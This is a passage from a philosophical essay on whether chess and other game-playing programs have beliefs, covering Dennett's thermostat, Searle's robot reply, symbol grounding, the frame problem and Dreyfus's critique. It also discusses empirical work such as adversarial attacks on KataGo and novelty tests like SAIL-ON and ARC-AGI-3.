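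It is less clear that all this is necessary for having thoughts about rooks. A girl who has learned chess entirely from an app that blocks illegal moves has never had to detect one, but most people would say that she plays chess and knows where her rook is. Haugeland could answer that she would be baffled if the app let a rook jump over a pawn. A program with the same error in its list of legal moves would use the jump to win. The difference seems real and is close to Davidson's point about surprise. But it is a stronger reason to deny that the program is a player than to deny that some of its states represent rooks.

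### Chess without the pieces

The best reply for the program is that chess has no hidden nature for it to miss. Gustafsson (2014) discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark, recorded in December 1929, that nobody can tell by looking at pieces of wood whether they are pawns or bishops, because "a pawn is the sum of rules for its moves". People play chess by post, blindfold or with bottle caps. A thought about horses needs some connection with horses, but a knight is just its role in the game. A system that keeps track of that role may therefore have states that are as fully about chess as anything can be.

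This reply handles Fodor's example fairly well. Unlike a simulated war, which kills nobody, a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. Rapaport hesitates between the two descriptions, writing that the computer simulates "or actually plays?" the game. If the brigades on the map really follow the rules of chess, the people watching them are watching chess with unusual pieces. Even the mirror image poses little problem for the reply, since the reflected position contains the same threats and calls for the same play.

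The reply also weakens the Chinese room argument as applied to chess. The woman with the rulebook could work out from it that the letters stand in eight rows of eight places, that an N jumps in a certain way, and that the outcome depends on the k. She would then know how to play chess, although not what it is called or that people play it for fun. The man in Searle's room could never learn from his rulebook which character means "rice". But the woman would learn chess by thinking about the rules, and the plain program only follows them.

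Having the structure of chess is still not the same as being about chess. A wooden set in the middle of a game has that structure too, and nobody thinks the set represents anything. The program does more with its stored board. It tries out moves that nobody has made, works out what would follow, and chooses accordingly, so that the stored board stands in for the game in a way that a set on a table usually doesn't. (A player who moves the pieces about to analyse a position uses the set in this way, but then she does the working out.)

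If the program's stored board is about an abstract position, the program has no beliefs about the physical board. Suppose someones types that a knight is on d4 when it is really on d5. The stored board correctly represents the position that was typed, so the program has no false belief about where the knight is on the table. It can only be wrong about what follows from a position, which is like making a mistake in arithmetic. A person at the board can also be wrong about where the knight is, and she can find out by looking.

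## What would perception add to a program's beliefs?

A chess program with a camera could find out for itself where the knight is. The camera might change what the program believes, or only how it receives the position. Dennett gave a reason to expect a change in belief when he described how someone might improve a thermostat.

### A thermostat that could run a train

A bare thermostat has a few states, one sensor and one switch. Dennett pointed out that the same mechanism, attached to other devices, could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. For the tank, an installer would replace the heat sensor with a float and the boiler with a pump, and the part in between would work as before. The thermostat's state is about a particular boiler only because the two are wired together, and the wiring is easy to change.

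The improvements he imagined, such as an eye, some geography and the ability to buy fuel, make such replacements harder. He described the effect in terms of *models*. In logic, a model of a set of statements assigns each symbol something to stand for so that all the statements are true. Equations work similarly. The equation x + y = 10 has eleven solutions in whole numbers from 0 up. If xy = 21 must also hold, only two remain, 7 and 3 or 3 and 7. If x must also be larger than y, x can only be 7, even though nobody has labelled it.

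The thermostat starts with one weak condition, that whenever A is too low, operating K raises it. This holds for temperature and a boiler, water and a pump, or speed and a throttle. Each improvement adds a condition:

- An eye that recognises shivering people requires A to be something whose lack makes people shiver. Water in a tank no longer fits, but a pump that gives patients a drug against chills still does.
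- The information that A is probably low in Winnipeg in December excludes the drug pump.
- Buying boiler fuel excludes a room with an electric heater, where the fuel would pile up unused.

The drug pump and the electric heater are not Dennett's examples, but his reasoning covers them. Dennett thought that after enough additions, we could no longer imagine another place where the device would work. If someone moved it, its senses would register the move and its states would change, whereas a bare thermostat moved from a bedroom to a water tank would not register the move.

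Even rich perception never narrows the set of possible models to exactly one. It rules out everything except near-perfect duplicates, and which of those a belief is about depends on the believer's actual connection to it. Dennett borrowed an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a planet called Twin Earth that is like ours in every detail except that what people there call water has a different chemical make-up. Someone moved there instantly would notice no difference, and her beliefs about the boiler in her cellar would fit the duplicate boiler equally well. They are about the boiler at home because that is the one she has dealt with, which is the same kind of answer as for the thermostat.

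The kind of eye the thermostat gets also matters. Dennett specified a general visual system rather than "a mere shivering-object detector". A device that can only detect shivering is little more than a second thermometer. A general system could also detect an open window or an empty room, and the thermostat could use these facts together, for instance by turning off the heating when nobody is there.

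### A camera over the board

The states of a chess engine that receives positions as text fit fewer things than a bare thermostat's do, but they still fit anything with the structure of chess, such as the war map or the mirror image.

Now suppose that a camera hangs over a real board and a network turns each picture into a position for the plain program to search. The mirror image no longer fits, because the camera picks up the colours of the squares, which chess notation leaves out. On a correctly placed board, d4 is dark and e4 is light. The program's entry for d4 now depends on what stands on one particular square of that board.

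The program can also make a new kind of mistake, in which it forecasts correctly from a position it has misread. In the position with the undefended knight, suppose that Black's pawn on h7 stands so close to the edge of its square that the network reads it as a pawn on h6. The program searches four half-moves, finds that the king could escape to h7, takes the knight and gets mated. The program that searches only three half-moves makes the same blunder because its forecast is wrong, even though it has the correct position. It would avoid the blunder by searching deeper, while the program that misread the board would avoid it if the pawn were straightened.

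A typing error can also give an engine a wrong position, but Dennett's account of false belief suggests a difference. He held that a false belief needs a history of mostly true ones. In one of his examples, a man believes something false because he rightly believes that Jones told him so, is pretty clever and didn't mean to deceive him. In another, a man wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar less than a yard from the stool.

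The engine that receives text is like the man who trusts Jones, except that it has no beliefs about its source, such as who typed the line or whether that person is reliable. A camera program can have counterparts to the true beliefs in the snake example. It can store where the camera hangs, which part of the picture shows h7 and how clear that part was, and it can check these records when a reading looks doubtful.

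Doubtful readings would be common. If the network reads each square correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per square, it would misread about one board in sixteen.

The program does better if it compares each picture with the position it already has. Suppose it has a knight on d4, nobody has made a move, and the network now reports a bishop there. Assume that people secretly swap pieces one time in 10,000, and that the network takes a knight for a bishop, or a bishop for a knight, in one picture out of 100. After n pictures that all show a bishop, Bayes' rule gives

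odds that it really is a bishop = (1/9,999) × 99ⁿ.

After one picture, the probability of a real bishop is about 1 per cent, so the program should keep its knight. After two pictures the probability is about 50 per cent, and after three about 99 per cent.

A program that does this distinguishes how the board looks from how it is. It can also decide that an earlier reading was wrong, which is closer to what Davidson meant by surprise than anything the text-fed engine does. He would probably have replied that arithmetic is no substitute for the idea of truth. But the program at least has two things to compare, a reading and a board that stays the same whether or not the reading is correct.

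### The same knight in a different light

That calculation assumed that the errors were independent. If a shadow makes the knight look like a bishop, three pictures taken from the same place will all contain the same error, and the program will become 99 per cent sure of something false. It would do better to take a picture from another angle, but the knight will look different from there, and the program has to recognise it as the same knight.

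Even telling white pieces from black ones can be hard when the lighting is uneven. Suppose a white piece reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and a black piece reflects 10 per cent. If half the board is in sunlight ten times as strong as the light on the shaded half, the camera receives 25 per cent more light from a black piece in the sun than from a white piece in the shade. A network that sorted pieces by brightness alone would confuse the two. It has to allow for the lighting, perhaps by comparing each piece with the squares around it.

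Psychologists call this ability *perceptual constancy*. It covers colour, size and shape, and it gives us a rough way to distinguish perceiving a thing from merely being affected by it. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as it warms up. If the sun falls on the strip in a cold room, the heating goes off. We can say that the thermostat misrepresents the room as warm or that it correctly represents the strip, and its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. If we gave the thermostat Dennett's eye, and it detected the sunlight on the strip and the people shivering and turned the heating on despite the warm strip, it would be using the strip's temperature as evidence about the room. It would then be much more natural to say that its state is about the room, and that the thermostat can be wrong about it.

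Many philosophers would also look at how a state came about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the common view that learning or evolution gives a state a function, and that the state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. When one of them fires without an edge, it misrepresents. A state can even be wrong most of the time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a needless escape does much less harm than a missed predator.

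The same could happen to a camera network that learned from the results of games. If missing an enemy queen usually loses the game and reporting one that isn't there only wastes a move, training may produce a network that reports too many queens. On this view, its state would still represent queens, though most of its reports of them could be false.

### The players and the room

A wider view would let the program detect events around the game. The table shows what each kind of input makes possible, assuming the program can use it well.

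| Input | New beliefs | New errors | What could replace the game unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation only | What follows from a position | Missing a mate beyond the search | A puzzle, a test file or a war map with the same rules |
| Camera over the board | A knight stands on this square; a king has fallen over; a rook has jumped over a pawn | Taking a knight for a bishop, or a pawn on h7 for one on h6 | A good photograph of the board |
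| Camera that also sees the players and the room | An elbow knocked the king over; the opponent has left; she is distracted | Taking an accident for a resignation, or deep thought for distraction | A careful staging of the whole scene |

A fallen king shows how the beliefs depend on one another. Players sometimes lay down their king to resign and sometimes knock it over by accident, and the board looks the same either way. A camera that sees the opponent's arm may help a program tell the two apart, but only if the program has some information about what people do on purpose and how they behave when they lose.

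An apparently illegal move raises a similar problem. If two successive pictures show a rook on opposite sides of a pawn, with no other change, the opponent may have cheated or made a mistake, or the network may have detected a pawn that isn't there. The program can take more pictures of the pawn even if only the board is in view, but if it can also see the players, it might detect that the opponent has noticed the mistake and is reaching out to put the rook back.

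Recognizing that an opponent is distracted is even harder. A programmer could count a player as distracted whenever her face points away from the board. Like the detector for shivering, this adds one more signal, and it would misjudge any player who stares at the ceiling while calculating. To do better, the program would need many other beliefs about people, in line with Davidson's point that beliefs come in large groups.

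The chess program would also need a way to act on the belief that its opponent is distracted, just as Dennett's thermostat needed new actions as well as new senses. If the program chooses legal moves by searching exactly as before, the distraction doesn't affect what it does. By Dennett's rule of ascribing only beliefs relevant to a system's interests, the program then has no belief about the distraction. The belief begins to matter if the program sets a trap because its opponent isn't paying attention, and would matter more if the program could also ask her whether she is all right. The program would also have to work out which of the thousands of facts in a picture of a room are relevant, which is a problem in itself.

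Some facts about a board position have nothing to do with chess. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagined a chess-like game in which White's pieces end up in the shape of a heart. He asked whether a language model given only the list of moves would work out that the players were now more likely to marry. A person looking at the board would see the heart at once. The list of moves contains the same information, because the moves fully determine the shape. But a program trained only to win has no use for that information, and adding a camera wouldn't help it, because the heart doesn't affect who wins.

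### Searle's answer to the robot

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that cameras could help at all. He was answering what he called the robot reply to his Chinese room. In that reply, a computer controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the robot appears to see, walk about, hammer nails and eat. Its supporters say this computer, unlike one that only exchanges text, would really understand things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the idea is that causal relations connect the robot's symbols to the things they apply to.

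Searle first pointed out that if a robot needs causal relations with the world in order to understand, as the reply implies, then manipulating symbols isn't enough, which is what he had been arguing. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only follows rules about the symbols' shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) says that on Searle's view the added sense organs supply "just more Chinese".

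The same applies to the woman who plays chess from a rulebook without ever having heard of the game. She would receive perhaps a million numbers, each giving the brightness of one point in a picture, instead of one line of text. After years of arithmetic, she would hand out more numbers, which would make an arm somewhere move a pawn. She would be worse off than before, because she could have worked out how to play chess from the letters and the rules for moving them, but she could hardly discover a chessboard in a million brightness values.

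This is odd if her understanding is supposed to show what the whole system represents. The camera connects the system to an actual board but makes it harder for the person inside to find out what is going on. It seems more likely that her understanding is a bad guide to the system's states.

When people say that the whole system understands, Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook. This answer is weaker against the robot, because the woman can memorise the rules but not the camera, the arm or the board, which the robot reply relies on. Searle would say that the camera and arm only connect her to the board by wires she knows nothing about. Still, his argument no longer shows that she contains everything that might matter to understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* treats the Chinese room as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese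 even though the part that manipulates its symbols doesn't.

Searle accepted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we would reasonably credit it with mental states until we learned how it worked. If we found that a man inside it was following formal rules, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He thought animals were different because we can't make sense of their behaviour without crediting them with mental states, and because they are made of similar stuff to us. Dennett would disagree about the robot, since he thought a system could have beliefs even if we could explain how it works.

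The two also disagree about thermostats. When McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this without argument. But he also wrote that real beliefs can be, for example, strong or weak, nervous or secure, and dogmatic or superstitious. The camera program that gave the swapped bishop a probability of 1 per cent, then 50, then 99 has something like weak and strong beliefs, but nothing much like a nervous one. On Dennett's view that would be partial progress, but Searle held that a programmed computer has no understanding at all.

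### The dictionary and the merry-go-round

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a narrower question, which was how a system's symbols could mean something in themselves and not just to the people who read them. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose you knew no language and tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every unknown word would lead to more unknown words, and you would never reach the things the words are about. Harnad was more hopeful than Searle, and he proposed a solution.

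Harnad's solution, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, uses two kinds of representation. *Iconic* representations preserve something of the shape that an object projects onto the senses. *Categorical* representations pick out the features that stay the same across a category, so the system can sort objects into kinds. Harnad expected neural networks to supply both, and a symbolic program to do the reasoning. The chess program with a camera is built almost exactly this way. The camera's picture is the iconic representation, the network picks out the features that knights have in common, and the plain program searches with the resulting symbol.

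Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects a symbol only to other things inside the system. The picture of a knight is another representation, and we still need to explain why it is about a knight. In their thought experiment, scientists give millions of people a brain implant at birth that records everything they perceive and do, then train a network to predict each few seconds of the recordings from what came before. The network would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would never have encountered a football itself, only recordings from people who had.

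The same problem affects language models, but they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version the *vector grounding problem*. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that only *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, can solve the problem. For a state to be grounded in this way, it must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and the system must have acquired or kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

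They think some language models can meet both conditions without a camera. People who deal with the world wrote the training text, and most people, too, know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written. Further training that rewards true answers gives the model a standard that depends on the facts.

A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick bears on how much structure text alone can carry. Language models read small grid worlds made of typed characters, with a few examples of what counted as "left" or "north". The largest model, GPT-3, could apply such words to new grids, even rotated ones. Rotating the whole grid leaves all the relations between directions unchanged, so those relations can't determine which way is north. The model has to work that out from the examples, much as a camera program uses the colours of the squares to work out which one is d4. Coelho Mollo and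 Millière agree that matching structure is not enough for reference, because a match is too easy to find.

If they are right, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program's states to be about something outside it. Their later post says a model with pixel input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels. Suppose two networks receive the same photographs of chess games. One learns to fill in missing parts of the pictures. The other directs an arm, and training corrects it whenever the arm reaches for a piece and misses. Both may develop a pattern of activity that occurs when there is a knight on d4. In the arm's network, training kept this pattern because it helped the arm find the knight, so the pattern meets both conditions. In the other network, training may have kept it only because it helped fill in the picture.

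Keeping track of a knight is also a good way to fill in a picture of one, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that something similar holds for models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game, since tracking the board helps them predict those moves. If so, a chess network trained on text could have states about positions without ever receiving a picture.

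Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the grounding problem remains open. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), any reference in language models is derivative, because the world shapes what people do, what they do shapes their language, and their language shapes the model. Adding a camera doesn't always remove this dependence on people. If people labelled the photographs used to train the chess network to recognise a knight, its categories depend on their practice too.

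Kryszak objected that the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller, a more refined version of the thermostat, also exist because they guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept some of this, because they say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything. If so, grounding gives a state something to be about, but whether the state is a belief depends on what else the system can do with it.

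### Pixels from a closed game

Programs had learned Atari games from pixels before AlphaZero, and the CoinRun network also learned from images. Later systems combine images with other kinds of data. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Gato, which Reed and colleagues introduced in 2022, trained on text, images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints. They are more interested in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the camera shows to whether an action succeeds.

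A program that plays from pixels may only be receiving the same position in a longer format, so pixel input alone doesn't show that it sees the game. In a printed chess diagram, for example, every square matches one of 26 small pictures, since there are twelve kinds of piece, each on a light or a dark square, and two kinds of empty square. A program could read every diagram in the same style without an error by comparing each square with all 26.

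A photograph of a real board is different because one position can produce an unlimited number of pictures, and one picture can come from several positions. Video games fall in between. In CoinRun, an obstacle appears at different places on the screen, and a single image doesn't show which way it is moving. A network that follows the obstacle from image to image is doing part of what perception does. But the game draws each image from its own exact record of where everything is, without a dirty lens or bad light, and it can show only what its programmers gave it a way to draw.

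The network's states could still be about the things on the screen. A coin in a game is a real game coin, just as a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. It is harder to tell whether the network represents the coin or only a patch of yellow. The network that tried to reach the keys in its own inventory raises the same doubt. A person would see that the pictures of those keys show what she is carrying. The network seems to have treated anything that looked like a key as a key, which is roughly what we should expect if going after such things had earned enough reward in training.

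Playing from pixels can involve modest perception, but the domain stays closed. The camera over a café table, by contrast, views an open domain, where a bottle cap can replace a lost pawn. The cap appears in the picture, so this information reaches the program for the first time. But if the network can only output one of twelve kinds of piece or an empty square, it has to classify the cap as one of those.

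## What must a program represent when the possibilities are not listed in advance?

A programmer could give the camera program a label for bottle caps, but the players in the next café may use a sugar lump. When something turns up that nobody listed, a program has to work out what it is, what difference it makes and whether that difference matters. A chess program doesn't have to work any of this out, because the rules settle it before the game starts.

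### What a move leaves alone

When Black's rook on d8 takes the undefended knight on d4, d8 becomes empty, the rook replaces the knight, it becomes White's turn and the move number goes up by one. Under the rules, nothing else on the board changes. No chess move alters more than four squares, the number altered by castling, which moves a king and a rook together. A program can therefore copy its entries for the other squares without checking them.

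Ordinary situations come with no such guarantee. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that could prove in formal logic that a plan would achieve its goal. In one of their examples, a man looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it. The program has the facts that he has a telephone, that his friend is at home, that looking up a listed number tells him the number, and that dialling the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. It still can't prove that the two will talk, because the facts about the telephone and the friend describe the situation before the man opened the book, and the program has no premise from which to infer that they hold afterwards. McCarthy and Hayes had to add, in effect, the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

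A *fluent* is anything that can vary from one situation to the next. With n actions and m fluents, a programmer might have to write down mn conditions about what stays the same. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy described the *frame problem* as how to avoid listing all the fluents that an action doesn't change.

Chess written out in this style would need 299,008 conditions, one for each pairing of AlphaZero's 4,672 conceivable moves with the 64 squares. In nearly all of them, the square would keep whatever was on it. One instruction can replace those: every square not listed in a move's description stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes suggested the same remedy for ordinary situations, which is to describe an action by what it changes and presume that everything else stays as it was.

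In chess, a program is never wrong to presume that anything the description of a move leaves out stays the same. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) uses the example of making a midnight snack to show where this presumption fails. If a program's description of carrying a plate to the table mentions only the plate, the program will conclude that the turkey on it is still in the kitchen. A programmer can add a rule that things on a plate move with it, but Dennett expected each such patch to create new problems.

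McCarthy and Hayes also saw that nobody can list everything that may go wrong with a plan, such as a plan to phone a friend. Someone may have torn the page out of the telephone book or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, or the friend may fall ill. They proposed a rule that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. The program could then conclude that it *probably* will, unless it also had a statement such as "the telephone system is out of order". They warned that this idea was very tentative.

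Dennett quotes a later illustration of McCarthy's, based on an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. When the setter excludes bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, and later objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. Suggestions and objections like these can't arise in a chess problem, because the rules define every possible move.

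### The battery and the bomb

Some researchers use "frame problem" only for the narrow question about unchanged facts. Dennett used it for a much wider question, which he introduced with a story about three robots.

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that information but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along with the battery.

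Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. When the bomb explodes, it is starting to prove that the wagon's wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. The next robot, R2D1, has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, when its bomb goes off.

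The plain chess program that takes the knight fails much as R1 does. It has the information that its rook is leaving the back row, but it stops before reaching the consequence that matters. Searching one half-move deeper fixes this, because the rules generate every consequence and there are few enough to check. The same fix fails for R1D1 because it operates in a room, where the consequences are endless and most, such as those about the wallpaper, are irrelevant.

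Dennett argued that the robots need more than better predictions. Suppose R1D1 had the correct probability for every effect of its actions that it could detect, including 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon and 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time to use it. So even a perfect answer to the philosophical problem of how to learn from experience would leave the frame problem unsolved.

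Dennett thought artificial intelligence deserved credit for discovering the frame problem, which he believed everyone has. People can make a midnight snack without considering irrelevant facts, such as facts about elephants, and philosophers had never explained how. He did not conclude that machines can't solve the problem.

### Worlds made of blocks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote programs for *micro-worlds*, small artificial settings such as a table with coloured blocks. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss its blocks in English and move them on request. The researchers hoped to make these settings gradually more realistic and then combine them.

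Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, says that micro-worlds avoid the problem of relevance because their designers decide beforehand which few features could matter. Success in them therefore gives no reason to expect success elsewhere. Joining micro-worlds together also cannot produce the everyday world. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that the world of business or the theatre makes sense only against a background of common human concerns, so each presupposes the everyday world and isn't a component of it. Chess depends on the same background, since its rules, though complete, don't explain why somebody might deliberately lose to a child.

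Dreyfus used an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show that a fact can be relevant to a subject it doesn't seem to belong to. A man betting on a horse race reads that a jockey's mother died the day before, and bets against the favourite. A computer might have the information that people often do less than their best after a death in the family. But nobody would have listed that information under horse racing, and it could be relevant to countless other subjects.

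The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed storing facts in "frames", each describing a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and what one can normally expect there. Dreyfus objected that a program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. That requires another frame specifying which facts are relevant to recognising parties, and so on. Dennett made the more practical objection that such programs do well while events follow the stereotype but can't recover when events depart from it, so someone has to redesign them.

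In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that there was none. This is a fair point against any claim of impossibility, though it doesn't supply the algorithm. A review in The New York Review of Books mentioned that the chess program MacHack had beaten Dreyfus. The loss was embarrassing for him, but it can't refute an argument about what happens outside closed domains. The reviewer's better reply was that the field had moved on from trying to solve the problem directly to accumulating know-how.

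Researchers then tried to write down common sense on a large scale. The best-known attempt was a project called CYC. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes its results as unimpressive given the project's huge resources. The paper also makes Dennett's point that stored knowledge is useless without a way to apply it.

Other researchers accepted much of the criticism and designed programs without a detailed internal description of the world. Phil Agre and David Chapman's Pengi played a video game in which a player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented roles rather than particular objects, so different blocks could fill the same role at different times. A rule then gave the response, such as kicking a block that came close. Dreyfus preferred this approach but pointed out that Pengi's designers had still decided in advance everything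 that could be relevant, and that the program learned nothing.

Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can, without magic, be sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Wheeler reads Dreyfus as holding that the problem arises partly from the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. If that is right, asking what a program must represent is a bad place to start. But a person who sees the bottle cap and plays on must at least treat it as a pawn, and it is hard to describe this without saying that she takes it for one.

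### A ring of stones

If Dreyfus's argument is right, programs should do badly in settings that neither their designers nor their training prepared them for. How badly they do may depend on how much the new setting differs from the familiar ones. The smallest difference is a position that the rules allow but that hardly ever came up in training.

Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a Go program constantly encounters new ones, and it usually plays them very well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that such a program plays badly. They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent, the *adversary*, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect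 its parameters, and during a game it could only place stones or pass like any other player.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. In response, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary against this version.

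In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72 per cent of games against the original KataGo searching ten million continuations a move.

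The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it has found a specific weakness that other superhuman Go programs share. Human experts have learned to exploit the same weakness and have beaten several of these programs.

Later attempts to remove the weakness have not succeeded. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes several defences. One trained KataGo on many positions where rings decide the game. Another replaced its type of neural network with a vision transformer, producing the first Go program of that type to play at professional level. Attackers who used rings beat every defence. The paper suggests that self-play may be the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may settle on a way of judging whether a group is safe that works for the groups those copies tend to build but fails for rings.

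KataGo has the complete rules and the complete position, and nothing on the board is of an unknown kind, so its defeat has nothing to do with the original frame problem. Its network apparently doesn't represent an important feature of the position that human amateurs learn easily. A spectator would say that KataGo believed its stones were safe. Even searching ten million continuations usually failed to correct this belief, probably because the network that evaluates the continuations makes the same mistake. So even when every possible position can be written down, a program may not distinguish the ones it needs to.

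### Moved bricks and changed rules

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) tested how well two kinds of program played when the layout changed. A3C, a widely used learning method, learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. A Schema Network learns causes and effects, such as that a ball hitting a brick brings a reward, and uses them to plan.

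Neither program practised on the altered layouts. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game, and the Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. The Schema Networks scored higher on every variation, even though the comparison counted only the best two of A3C's five training runs and averaged all five for the Schema Networks. In the Middle Wall and Random Target variations, the Schema Networks aimed the ball at the bricks, while A3C adapted poorly.

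A3C's difficulty resembles that of the CoinRun network that ran past the moved coin. A program that has stored what to do, but not why, has nothing to adjust when the layout changes. The Schema Networks' success is more limited than it may look. The variations changed only the game's arrangement and not its laws, so a correct model of the original game was in principle enough to play all of them perfectly.

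The United States defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty), which tested programs on changes their builders had not foreseen. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a Monopoly simulator used in these tests. The people who build the game-playing programs don't control the simulator, so they can't prepare for a particular change.

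*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's program did when independent evaluators tested it. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three simple opponents. In one of those games, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. They changed the classes of things in the game, their attributes or how the game represents them, at three levels of difficulty. These are some of the results, in per cent.

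| Change | Program's detection score | Games it won | Games won by its best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

A program no better than its three opponents would win 25 per cent of the games. This program won barely more than that after the hard changes of class, although it had detected those changes more often than the easy ones. It detected fewer than a third of the hard changes of representation, but won more games after them than when nothing changed.

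So noticing a change and coping with it are different abilities. Some changes may not have mattered to good play, or may have hurt the opponents more, and ignoring those is not a failure. A program that stopped to investigate everything new would fail to act, like R2D1 outside the locked room. But detecting a harmful change doesn't help a program that keeps playing as before.

### Games without instructions

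The Monopoly programs were written to play a game known in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces games that measure how efficiently a system can master a game it has never encountered. The player has to explore, form a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

An early version of ARC-AGI-3 had six games. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each had eight to ten levels, and every new level introduced new mechanics. A player who has worked out one level must therefore be ready to revise their model of the game in the next. In the official evaluation, a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, but the number of steps served as a tiebreaker, so blind trial and error was a poor strategy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls the required ability *world model induction*, which means quickly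 building an internal representation of an environment through exploration and refining that representation along the way.

People can solve all the test's environments. AI systems did far worse when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, and the launch paper called it the only unsaturated general test of this kind. Newer models have done much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the scoring was meant to compare how many actions people and AI systems need, so a score is not simply the share of games solved.

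It is hard to know how unfamiliar the games are to a particular model. The launch paper warns that earlier ARC tests became vulnerable as developers' training data grew to target them directly. A model that has been trained on many small puzzle games may have learned what they are usually like, for example that things which change colour tend to matter. Such knowledge is useful, and human players have it too, but it would make a high score weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a setting that doesn't resemble a puzzle game.

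### Has the objection been answered?

Haugeland, who shared Dreyfus's low opinion of micro-worlds, imagined offering SHRDLU a squirtgun in exchange for a big red block. SHRDLU replies that it doesn't know the word "trade". The operator explains that a trade is a free exchange of property, but "free" isn't in SHRDLU's vocabulary either. Each explanation relies on concepts the program lacks, because trading involves people, property and what somebody already has, and the world of blocks includes none of these.

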